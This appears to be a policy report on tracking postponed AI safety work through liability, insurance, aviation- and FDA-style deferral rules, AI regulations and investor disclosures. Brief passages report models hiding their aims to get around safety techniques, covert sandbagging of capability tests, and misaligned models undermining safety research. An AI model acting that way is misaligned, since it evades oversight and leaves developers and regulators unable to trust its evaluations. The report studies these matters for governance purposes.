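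In seven of the nine models, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm, and an AI that could solve all the tasks increased it much further. No single factor explained most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and details of the study support this advice. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value and gave an estimate one third as large, which would mean that AI made attackers less effective. Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, as they should, but others hardly widened theirs.

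Even if the numbers were reliable, they wouldn't give the price of a safety gap. The study assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so it doesn't measure how much harm a safeguard prevents. To price a missing safeguard, somebody would need to run the models with and without the safeguard and take the difference. They would also have to work out how many attackers would switch to another company's model.

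### Why a developer's own price is too low

Suppose a developer has assets of $1 billion, and one of its gaps has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm during the year before the model retires. The exposure is $100 million. But the developer can lose only the $1 billion it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and its victims would bear the other $90 million. A $20 million repair therefore looks like a waste of money to the developer.

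The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it caused, but little can be collected beyond the company's assets, so the problem remains even if courts are perfectly fair and victims can prove everything.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed their investors to rescue them. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously since then, so a loss of that size would probably threaten them less now.

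No AI company could pay for a pandemic that its model helped to start. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion for the United States alone. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) calls the worst cases an "extreme judgment-proof problem" because there may be hardly anyone left to hold responsible.

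A company that could pay for the harm it causes may still set the price of postponed safety work too low. Trout argues that for the largest developers, other pressures matter more than limited assets. Each company is racing for market share, and its safety research also benefits rivals that paid nothing for it. An accident at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company that took the risk would bear only part of that damage.

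### Strict liability

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Courts sometimes decide this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would have prevented. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Sailing without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost.

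A debt card would list a cheap repair next to a large exposure, so a court could use it to make the same comparison. That gives developers a reason not to write one. Trout and colleagues report that companies already do something similar after cyberattacks, burying the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

Strict liability would make developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this with the rule in many places for owners of dangerous animals. A tiger's owner is responsible for anyone it hurts, however good the cage was. Developers who had to pay either way would have less reason to hide what they knew and more reason to find the cheapest way to prevent harm.

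Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, might curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The open-source objection seems the most serious. A developer that has to pay for any harm strangers do with a model they downloaded, and can't recall it, may decide never to release one. Some people would welcome that, but it would also stop many harmless releases. Strict liability also doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, since a company with $1 billion can't pay $10 billion under any liability rule.

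### What insurers cover now

Most insurance for AI harm is accidental and comes from general policies that cover losses from AI without mentioning it, which Trout and colleagues call "silent coverage". The insurer hasn't charged for the risk and may not know it is covering it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

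Insurers have started to exclude AI from coverage instead. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and insurers including WR Berkley and Cincinnati Financial have filed their own. US regulators have approved more than 80% of such filings. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers hadn't checked their policies.

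John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026) in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build a proper market for AI insurance.

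A few specialist insurers now sell AI policies that cover losses from problems such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. That would pay for at most 0.5% of a $10 billion incident. Ordinary policies almost always exclude war, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, so they don't cover several of the worst AI disasters, regardless of their terms on AI. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

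For smaller risks, insurance could produce a price. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base premiums partly on safety tests and to charge less if a customer gives testers deeper access. Suppose an insurer charges $400,000 a year and would charge $250,000 if the customer closed a particular safety gap. The $150,000 discount is an outsider's estimate of what that gap costs per year, and the insurer loses money if the estimate is too low.

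The estimate may still be inaccurate. Insurers normally rely on past claims, which can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then the models have changed. Three companies also supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses use, so one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. This makes an insurer's yearly losses harder to predict than if its customers' risks were unrelated.

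### Compulsory insurance and a mutual insurer

Governments could require developers to carry insurance. This would bring in money from outside the company, which strict liability alone does not. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also argues that insurers would judge risks more honestly than auditors whom the developers choose, because the insurers' own capital would be at stake.

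Trout thinks a broad insurance requirement would be a mistake, since customers and courts already give developers reasons to prevent small, frequent accidents. Trout would require insurance only for catastrophes and stop a developer from using an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else. Otherwise, the developer could meet the requirement by moving its own money from one account to another.

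*Investigating an insurance for AI startup* raises the objection that large developers mostly don't need outside insurance and understand their risks much better than an insurer would. Because developers don't need insurance, some people want the law to require it. The insurer's lack of information is a harder problem, because an insurer that can't tell a safe developer from a dangerous one has to charge both the same. Insurance can also make customers less careful, and insurers have sometimes cut prices to win business or encouraged companies to comply only on paper and hide information. Trout accepts all this but expects insurers to do better with rare catastrophes, if the law sets up the market properly.

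*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, September 2026) proposes that the leading developers insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. The American nuclear industry already has a mutual, which Trout and colleagues credit with helping the industry regulate itself.

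The nuclear industry also shows how to divide a very large loss. After a meltdown, private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear companies would together pay the next $13 billion or so, and the government would step in after that. If five AI developers shared a $10 billion loss on the same terms, insurers would pay $500 million and each developer would pay $1.9 billion. Four of them would be paying for a gap in another developer's model, so they would have a strong interest in what safety work their rivals had left undone.

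But a mutual with five members can't spread risk widely, and several members' models might share a fault if they were trained in similar ways. Members would also have to reveal their weaknesses to rivals, and they might quietly agree on easy standards. Kierans and colleagues also note that the legal cap on nuclear companies' liability doesn't limit the harm an accident can do. The three people proposing the mutual all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could profit from a larger market for AI insurance. That is no reason to dismiss the idea, but it would be useful to hear more from people without a financial interest in it.

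Other proposals would bring in investors or the state. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. The interest that buyers demanded would give outsiders a rough market price for the risk, but Trout and colleagues doubt that investors know enough about AI companies to set that price well. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests adapting the US government's terrorism insurance programme, set up after the attacks of September 2001. That programme brought insurers back into the market, although there is evidence that the subsidy made people less careful.

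Trout's 2024 proposal goes further by requiring developers to buy government insurance against catastrophes, with fees based on surveys of experts. A developer would have to pay for risks far larger than its assets. However, the cybersecurity study suggests that such surveys would produce a very wide range of estimates, and the companies paying the fees would argue for the lowest ones.

### A loan or an option?

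The way these prices behave suggests a loan may be the wrong comparison. Unlike a borrower, who knows how much to repay and when, a developer with a safety gap has no repayment schedule and may end up paying nothing or losing the whole company.

Releasing a model early is closer to selling an option. The seller is paid now and promises to cover somebody's loss if a certain event happens later. Usually the event doesn't happen and the seller keeps the money, but occasionally the seller loses many times what it earned. A developer that releases a model early similarly gets its revenue at once and faces a small chance of an enormous loss.

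The comparison explains why a good record can be misleading. Unlike a borrower in trouble, who misses payments, an option seller can look successful for years. If the gap in the worked example has a 5% chance of causing an incident each year, there is a 60% chance of ten years without one. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, ten quiet years are 99% likely. A decade without an incident would therefore be weak evidence of which estimate was right.

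Options also fit the problem of attackers who choose their moment, because the buyer of an option often decides when to use it.

In other ways the comparison is too favorable to developers. Option buyers choose to buy and can check that the seller is able to pay, whereas the people a safety gap would harm never agreed to the risk and would bear any loss beyond the developer's assets. Calling safety gaps options describes the danger better but doesn't make it easier to calculate, because traders price many options from the market price of a share or a currency, and nobody trades safety gaps.

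The cost of the repair still resembles a loan, because a developer can pay it at any time and it may grow in the meantime. A ledger could record the repair as a debt and the exposure as an option that the developer has sold.

People who build these models say an exposure of "$10,000 to $500 million" is worth publishing, even though it might seem too vague, because giving no estimate is worse. Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, which a rating such as "low" doesn't. Managers drawing up a budget also tend to treat a missing estimate as zero, which is outside the range.

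This reply is convincing if the developer publishes the inputs along with the result. Suppose one expert expects a 0.1% chance each year of a $10 billion loss, and another expects a 5% chance each year of a $200 million loss. Both put the exposure at $10 million a year and might think they agree. But a large developer could cover a $200 million loss from its own funds, while a $10 billion loss could bankrupt most companies. The experts would discover their disagreement only by comparing the probability and the loss behind each estimate.

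## How could regulators track it?

Regulators could track postponed AI safety work much as they track broken aircraft equipment and unfinished drug studies. In both fields, regulators let a company put off certain safety work as long as it records the work and finishes it by a set date. The main AI rules don't yet require this. Developers must explain how they manage risk, but they can mostly decide for themselves which work is outstanding and when it is due.

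### Flying with broken equipment

US regulations require all the equipment installed on an aircraft to work whenever it flies. Taken literally, this would ground an airliner over one faulty gauge even if it had two others. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, concluded that aircraft could stay as safe as their certification required without such strict compliance, so it lets operators use a minimum equipment list that allows an aircraft to fly with certain faults for a short time before they are repaired.

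According to NATA (2024), an American aviation trade association, each list is specific to an aircraft and comes from the manufacturer's master list. The aircraft's list names the items that may be out of order and any procedures the crew must then follow. For example, an aircraft with a broken anti-icing system may be allowed to fly only where nobody has reported or forecast ice, which keeps it out of the conditions that would make the fault dangerous.

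Each item also has a repair category. Bentley (2017), in training material for operators, explains that the day of discovery doesn't count towards the three-day limit or the longer limits.

| Category | Time limit | Deadline for a fault found on a Monday |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item, in days, flights or flying hours | Depends on the item |
| B | 3 calendar days | End of Thursday |
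| C | 10 calendar days | End of Thursday the following week |
| D | 120 calendar days | About four months later |

When the time runs out, the aircraft has to stay on the ground until an engineer fixes the fault. An airline may have permission to extend a B or C limit, but it must tell the FAA when it does.

Equipment that matters for airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work. A pilot can't decide that a new kind of fault is acceptable just because nobody has considered it. Crews also have to think about how permitted faults might interact, since the list can't cover every combination.

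The time limits don't apply to everyone. James Albright, a pilot who writes about flight rules, explains that private operators may have until the next regular inspection to fix faults, depending on their FAA authorisation and how their list was written. Two aircraft with the same fault could therefore have different deadlines.

Tolerable faults are also easier to identify in advance in aviation than in AI, because engineers generally know how an aircraft behaves without a particular part. An AI developer often doesn't know how a model would behave without a safeguard, especially if the missing item is the test that would have shown this.

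### Selling a drug before the studies are finished

American drug regulation is a closer match for missing evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes approves a drug on condition that its maker carries out further studies. It calls these studies postmarketing requirements if the law requires them, and postmarketing commitments if the company agrees to them voluntarily.

The Federal Register (2003) lists the dates that each study's schedule is expected to include, such as those for submitting the plan, finishing recruitment, completing the study and sending in the final report. A company that can't find enough patients will miss the recruitment date, so the FDA can see the problem well before the final report is due.

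Companies report on each study every year, and the FDA publishes the study's status. The table applies the FDA's categories to the chatbot that nobody has tested in Swahili.

| Status | Drug study | Swahili test |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Not started, but not yet late | The test is due in July, and it is only January |
| Ongoing | On or ahead of schedule | Staff are running it on time |
| Delayed | Behind the original schedule | It is August, and they haven't finished |
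| Terminated | Stopped early, with no final report yet | Staff gave up halfway |
| Submitted | The company has sent its final report | The developer says the chatbot passed |
| Fulfilled | The FDA agrees that the company has met its obligation | The regulator accepts the result |
| Released | The FDA agrees that the study is no longer feasible or useful | The developer has blocked Swahili, so the test is unnecessary |

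A company has to keep reporting on a study until the FDA decides that the company has fulfilled its obligation or that the study is no longer worth doing, according to the agency's notice in the Federal Register. The FDA also generally judges whether a study is late by its original schedule. Under the same rule, the study of a secure research environment in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap would have counted as late from May, even after Anthropic moved the deadline to September.

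The FDA also tracks a backlog of old studies as a fixed group. In its seventeenth annual review of the backlog, it was still following the same studies, correcting the total when it found a duplicate or a merged record. Because no new studies enter the group, a rise in new obligations can't look like a failure to finish old ones. An AI regulator could track all the safety gaps open on a given day in the same way.

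In fiscal 2024, 70% of open requirements (1,147 of 1,636) and 80% of open commitments (307 of 386) were on schedule, according to *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements commitments progressing on schedule* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The other 489 requirements and 79 commitments were off schedule, meaning the company had missed a date in its original plan. The figures don't show whether a study is a week or several years behind.

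The FDA has also found it hard to act when a study fails to confirm a drug's benefit. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the maker run a study to confirm the benefit. The 2019 results showed none. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

Makena had gone through accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition on early signs that it works. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirming study be under way before it approves such a drug. Congress also gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing approval, which it can use if the company doesn't carry out the study with due diligence. Companies must now report on these studies every 180 days instead of once a year.

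### Five things the two systems have in common

Aviation and medicine handle deferral differently, but both systems have five features that an AI regulator could copy:

- There is a list of what the company may put off. Anything else has to be finished first.
- Each item has a deadline, and in medicine there are earlier dates to check progress.
- Somebody owns the work. This is the operator of the aircraft or the company that holds the drug approval.
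- An outsider can check the status, either in a public database or by inspecting the operator's records.
- Something happens if the deadline passes. An overdue aircraft stays on the ground, and the FDA can move to withdraw a drug.

The last feature works much better in aviation because the consequence is automatic. An aircraft with an overdue fault stops flying without the FAA having to prove that the fault is dangerous. The FDA, however, has to start a procedure, and by then patients and doctors may rely on the drug.

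### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine violators was due to start on 2 August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

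A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a model report when it puts a model on the market. In the report, it has to justify its view that the risks are acceptable and state which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. For the chatbot, one such condition might be connecting it to email and payments. The AI Office would then know in advance which change should lead to new safety work.

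The developer must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds. It must also make senior managers responsible for the risks. The code also lets a developer acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim report on time.

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable involves setting tiers. The relevant measure, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires these tiers to be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, with at least one that the model hasn't reached. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

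This is a real default, but a missed deadline doesn't trigger it. Suppose the developer reports that it hasn't yet run the Swahili test but considers the risk acceptable. It could repeat this in every six-monthly update for two years. The AI Office would have five reports of the same gap and could challenge the developer's judgement, but the code sets no date by which the developer must run the test.

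The EU can impose heavier penalties than the American states. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, follow and prominently publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and regularly send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

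SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, which makes the developer's promises enforceable only if they are in that framework. Anthropic said in July 2026 that its Frontier Compliance Framework is its framework for SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is part of the voluntary policy, so California probably couldn't penalise Anthropic for missing one of the roadmap's dates.

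This gives developers a reason to keep deadlines out of their legal frameworks. A developer that promises in its framework to test every supported language by July may have to pay a penalty for running late, while making the same promise in a blog post mainly risks embarrassment. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish a yearly report. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

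The version the legislature originally passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, which was the law's closest equivalent to grounding an aircraft. A $1 million penalty is a weak substitute, because a developer whose release earns $10 million a month would make that back in about three days.

The New York office could still ask every developer for the same list of outstanding work each year. It could then compare developers, which nobody can do with today's system cards. But a court or Congress could override either state's law, so developers can't be certain the requirements will last.

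### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that companies should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The internal team and the board committee are both supposed to make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

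The accord had no dates until the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
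| 31 January 2027 | Have set the minimum standards that its controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These deadlines cover only setting up the oversight. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits or fixing what the auditors find. The last commitment is weaker than the others because the White House statement says only that companies "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

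The roadmaps due on 31 December seem the most promising part. If each company listed the controls it lacks, who would build them and by when, the six roadmaps would come close to being the industry's first register of deferred safety work. If they contain only general plans, they will add little to what the companies already publish.

The accord is voluntary, creates no new regulatory requirements, and sets no penalty for a company that misses a date. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In October, the administration's AI task force started work with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents, warning that it wouldn't tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

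The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Feature | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of work the developer may put off | No | No | No | Possibly, in the December roadmaps |
| Deadline for that work | No, only for reports | Only if the developer sets one in its framework | Only if the developer sets one | Only for setting up oversight |
| Owner | Senior managers | The developer | The developer | Internal team and board committee |
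| Status that outsiders can check | Reports to the AI Office, some public summaries | Public framework and model reports, some filings with the state | Public protocol, yearly report by the new office | Outside auditor |
| Default if a deadline passes | No, but the developer must act on unacceptable risk | Possible fine if it breaks its framework | Possible fine | None |

All four address who is responsible and give some outsiders access to some information. None lists permitted deferrals with a deadline for each, and without a deadline nothing triggers a default.

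Companies' own policies are an unreliable substitute because companies can rewrite them. An airline can't remove an expired item's time limit that way. When METR compared twelve AI companies' policies in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy had both, but the company dropped its commitment to pause two months later.

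### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator also needs to know whether the developer's list is accurate. One way to check is to give outsiders internal access, as Anthropic has begun to do. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks at Anthropic, and can use internal tools with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can redact information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

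Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Letting evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions is a compromise. The public has to trust the evaluators' judgement, but that is better than having only the company's.

The public may still miss much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly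 what is missing. However, they can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A regulator doesn't build competing models, so it could see the unredacted evidence without that risk if it kept the evidence secure.

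Redactions needn't be so extensive. In a pilot earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But METR was assessing the risk from misaligned agents, and evidence about how quickly a company's research is progressing may be more commercially sensitive.

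Evaluators and companies may also disagree about when to publish findings. A company might want to delay publication while it repairs a dangerous weakness, which could be reasonable. But they should agree on a maximum delay in advance, because otherwise the public might learn about a gap only after the company has replaced the model.

Critics doubt that such evaluators can hold a company to account. In September, before METR's staff moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

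The criticism that evaluators lack authority is hard to answer. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank examiner represents a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR can only publish what it finds, and can't keep a model off the market. Publishing is still useful, since METR's published disagreements with Anthropic have been quite specific.

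A regulator's size matters less if the developer keeps a good list of its known gaps. Six people could probably check whether a developer had closed thirty known gaps, but they would struggle to search the whole company for unrecorded ones. They would also need to test the model together with the software around it. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face points out that testing only the model may miss the effect of that software, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A regulator would make this mistake if it accepted a test of the January chatbot as evidence about the July agent.

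In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. By 15 December, Anthropic plans to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence. If a government appointed and paid the evaluators, a company couldn't end the arrangement because it disliked their findings.

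### Would developers stop writing things down?

If regulators can punish a developer for the gaps in its register, the developer's lawyers may tell the engineers to record fewer of them. The number of recorded gaps would then fall even as the company became less safe.

Aviation partly avoids this because recording a permitted fault makes the flight legal. An airline that flies with an unrecorded fault breaks the rules, even if the fault is a permitted one. An AI law could similarly let a developer release a model with a gap on the approved list if it recorded the gap, and make it illegal to hide a gap it knew about.

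For developers to record gaps rather than hide them, the penalty for hiding one and the chance of getting caught would have to be high enough. Suppose recording a gap would force a developer to limit its model, at a cost of $3 million, and the penalty for hiding it is $10 million. If inspectors find one hidden gap in ten, hiding it costs the developer $1 million on average, which is less than recording it. If they find half, hiding it costs $5 million on average, and recording it is cheaper. Embedded evaluators could raise the chance of getting caught considerably, because they can talk to staff and look at internal records.

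Developers could also file their registers confidentially. American pilots report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the FAA generally doesn't penalize them for an unintentional mistake if they report it within ten days. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that reports a gap promptly and then meets its deadline, but it shouldn't protect one that ignores the gap after reporting it.

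Confidentiality hurts victims who need the register to prove that the developer knew about a danger. One compromise would be to keep an entry confidential while the gap is open, but let a court see it if the gap causes harm. That would weaken the protection, and some companies would probably still write their entries very cautiously.

### Closing the easy items

A developer could close most of the items on its list and still leave a serious gap open, as at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The FDA's 70% figure has a similar problem because it gives a small laboratory study the same weight as a trial with thousands of patients.

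An AI regulator could ask for different numbers, such as the age of the oldest serious gap and the number of serious gaps past their original deadlines. Closing 50 trivial items would not change either number. The FDA's separate categories for "fulfilled" and "released" would also help, because they would distinguish a developer that repairs a gap from one that makes it irrelevant by withdrawing a feature.

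Someone still has to decide which gaps are serious. If developers decide, they can make the numbers look better by downgrading items, as happened with the fire risk on the Nimrod. In aviation, the regulator approves the repair categories before anyone finds a particular fault. An AI regulator could similarly decide in advance that any missing safeguard against biological weapons is serious, whatever the developer thinks of its own case.

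### Keeping the list from attackers

The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep the technical details private, but the public doesn't need those details to tell whether a developer is late.

For the Swahili gap, the regulator could receive the full debt card, including the language and the planned fix, but publish only "one language test outstanding, due in July, payments delayed by an hour in the meantime". If the developer supports only a few languages, even this might reveal too much, because an attacker could try each one. The regulator could then leave out that it is a language test until the developer has finished it.

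Security researchers already use a similar approach, often telling a software company about a flaw privately and publishing the details after about 90 days. This gives the company time to fix the flaw and a reason to hurry. The same approach would suit an ordinary jailbreak, but it would be dangerous for a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, because publishing the details would help attackers without helping the developer.

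A confidential register would be a valuable target for theft because it would list every developer's known weaknesses. It might be safer for regulators to inspect the most sensitive entries at the companies' offices than to collect them all in one place.

### Deadlines for unsolved problems

A regulator cannot make OpenAI discover a way to catch covert sandbagging by a set date. A deadline for solving an open scientific problem would either have no effect or tempt the company to declare success too early.

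The regulator could set a deadline for a decision instead. By 30 June, the developer would have to either produce evidence that outside evaluators accept or restrict the model. Aircraft with broken anti-icing systems are handled similarly, since crews can avoid icy conditions without first repairing the system.

A developer that can't rule out sandbagging could assume that the model has the dangerous ability and apply the safeguards that ability would require. For example, if the developer can't trust a test showing that the model is poor at hacking, it could limit access as if the model were good at hacking. The limits might prove unnecessary and would cost the developer some revenue, but the lost revenue would also give it a reason to fund research on detecting sandbagging.

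If the only penalty for missing a deadline is withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses depend on, a regulator may keep granting extensions, much as the FDA took years to remove Makena. The regulator could start with smaller restrictions. In the first month after a missed deadline, the developer couldn't give the model new tools. In the second, it couldn't take new customers for the affected use, and after that it would have to switch that use off. Because each step would follow automatically, the regulator wouldn't have to argue about the risk each time.

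None of this works for a model that people have already downloaded. For these models, regulators would have to make the list of permitted deferrals much shorter and leave out any gap that the developer could make safe only by limiting use later.

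## What can investors see?

Investors can learn from a prospectus what an AI developer thinks might go wrong, but they can't tell from a list of risks how much safety work the company has postponed or whether the backlog is growing. They can learn more by comparing the company's other public documents, although every sign they find there can mislead them.

Anthropic is the best example because it recently had to describe itself to investors in detail. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

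### Ninety-three pages of risk

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Chakravorti puts the risk section at 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing.

Several of the warnings concern safeguards falling behind. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI research done by AI could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a related warning that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their aims, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The models also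 do some of the company's safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect it.

These statements are frank, but the section's length is a poor measure of the danger. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in its main body to risks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic may face more risk than SpaceX, be more candid, or have more cautious lawyers. OpenAI can't be compared yet, because it sent the regulator preliminary paperwork in June but has since delayed its plans to go public.

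Even Anthropic's own page counts point both ways. A September draft had roughly 80 pages of risks in a main body of 261 pages, or 31%. The October filing had 13 more pages of risks, but they made up only 28% of the total. (The reporters may have counted pages differently.)

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" because the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Reuters, by contrast, called the warning extraordinary for a company selling the technology. Both reactions make sense. Few companies warn investors about human extinction at all, but Anthropic also had to cover staff turnover, regulation, and shortages of computing power, so a long risk section can still contain little about the worst outcomes.

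Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If a developer warns of a danger in general terms, shareholders will find it harder to claim later that the company hid it, but a victim's lawyer can quote a description of a specific safety gap in court. The safest course for the company is therefore to publish a long list of general dangers, which is of little use to anyone trying to track unfinished safety work.

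### Why a warning isn't a measurement

The same filing also contains measured obligations, so investors can see how much Anthropic has promised, to whom, and how the amount is changing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its commitment to Google's cloud business had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

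The warning about safeguards gives an investor none of this. Anthropic wrote that falling behind could make incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation more likely, and "could adversely affect our business". An investor can't tell from this whether the chance is 1% or 50%, or whether it has doubled since last year. Anthropic could truthfully repeat the warning every year, even if its backlog tripled or disappeared.

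US securities rules require a company to describe its main risks but generally don't require it to estimate their probability or size. The regulator doesn't vouch for these descriptions either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

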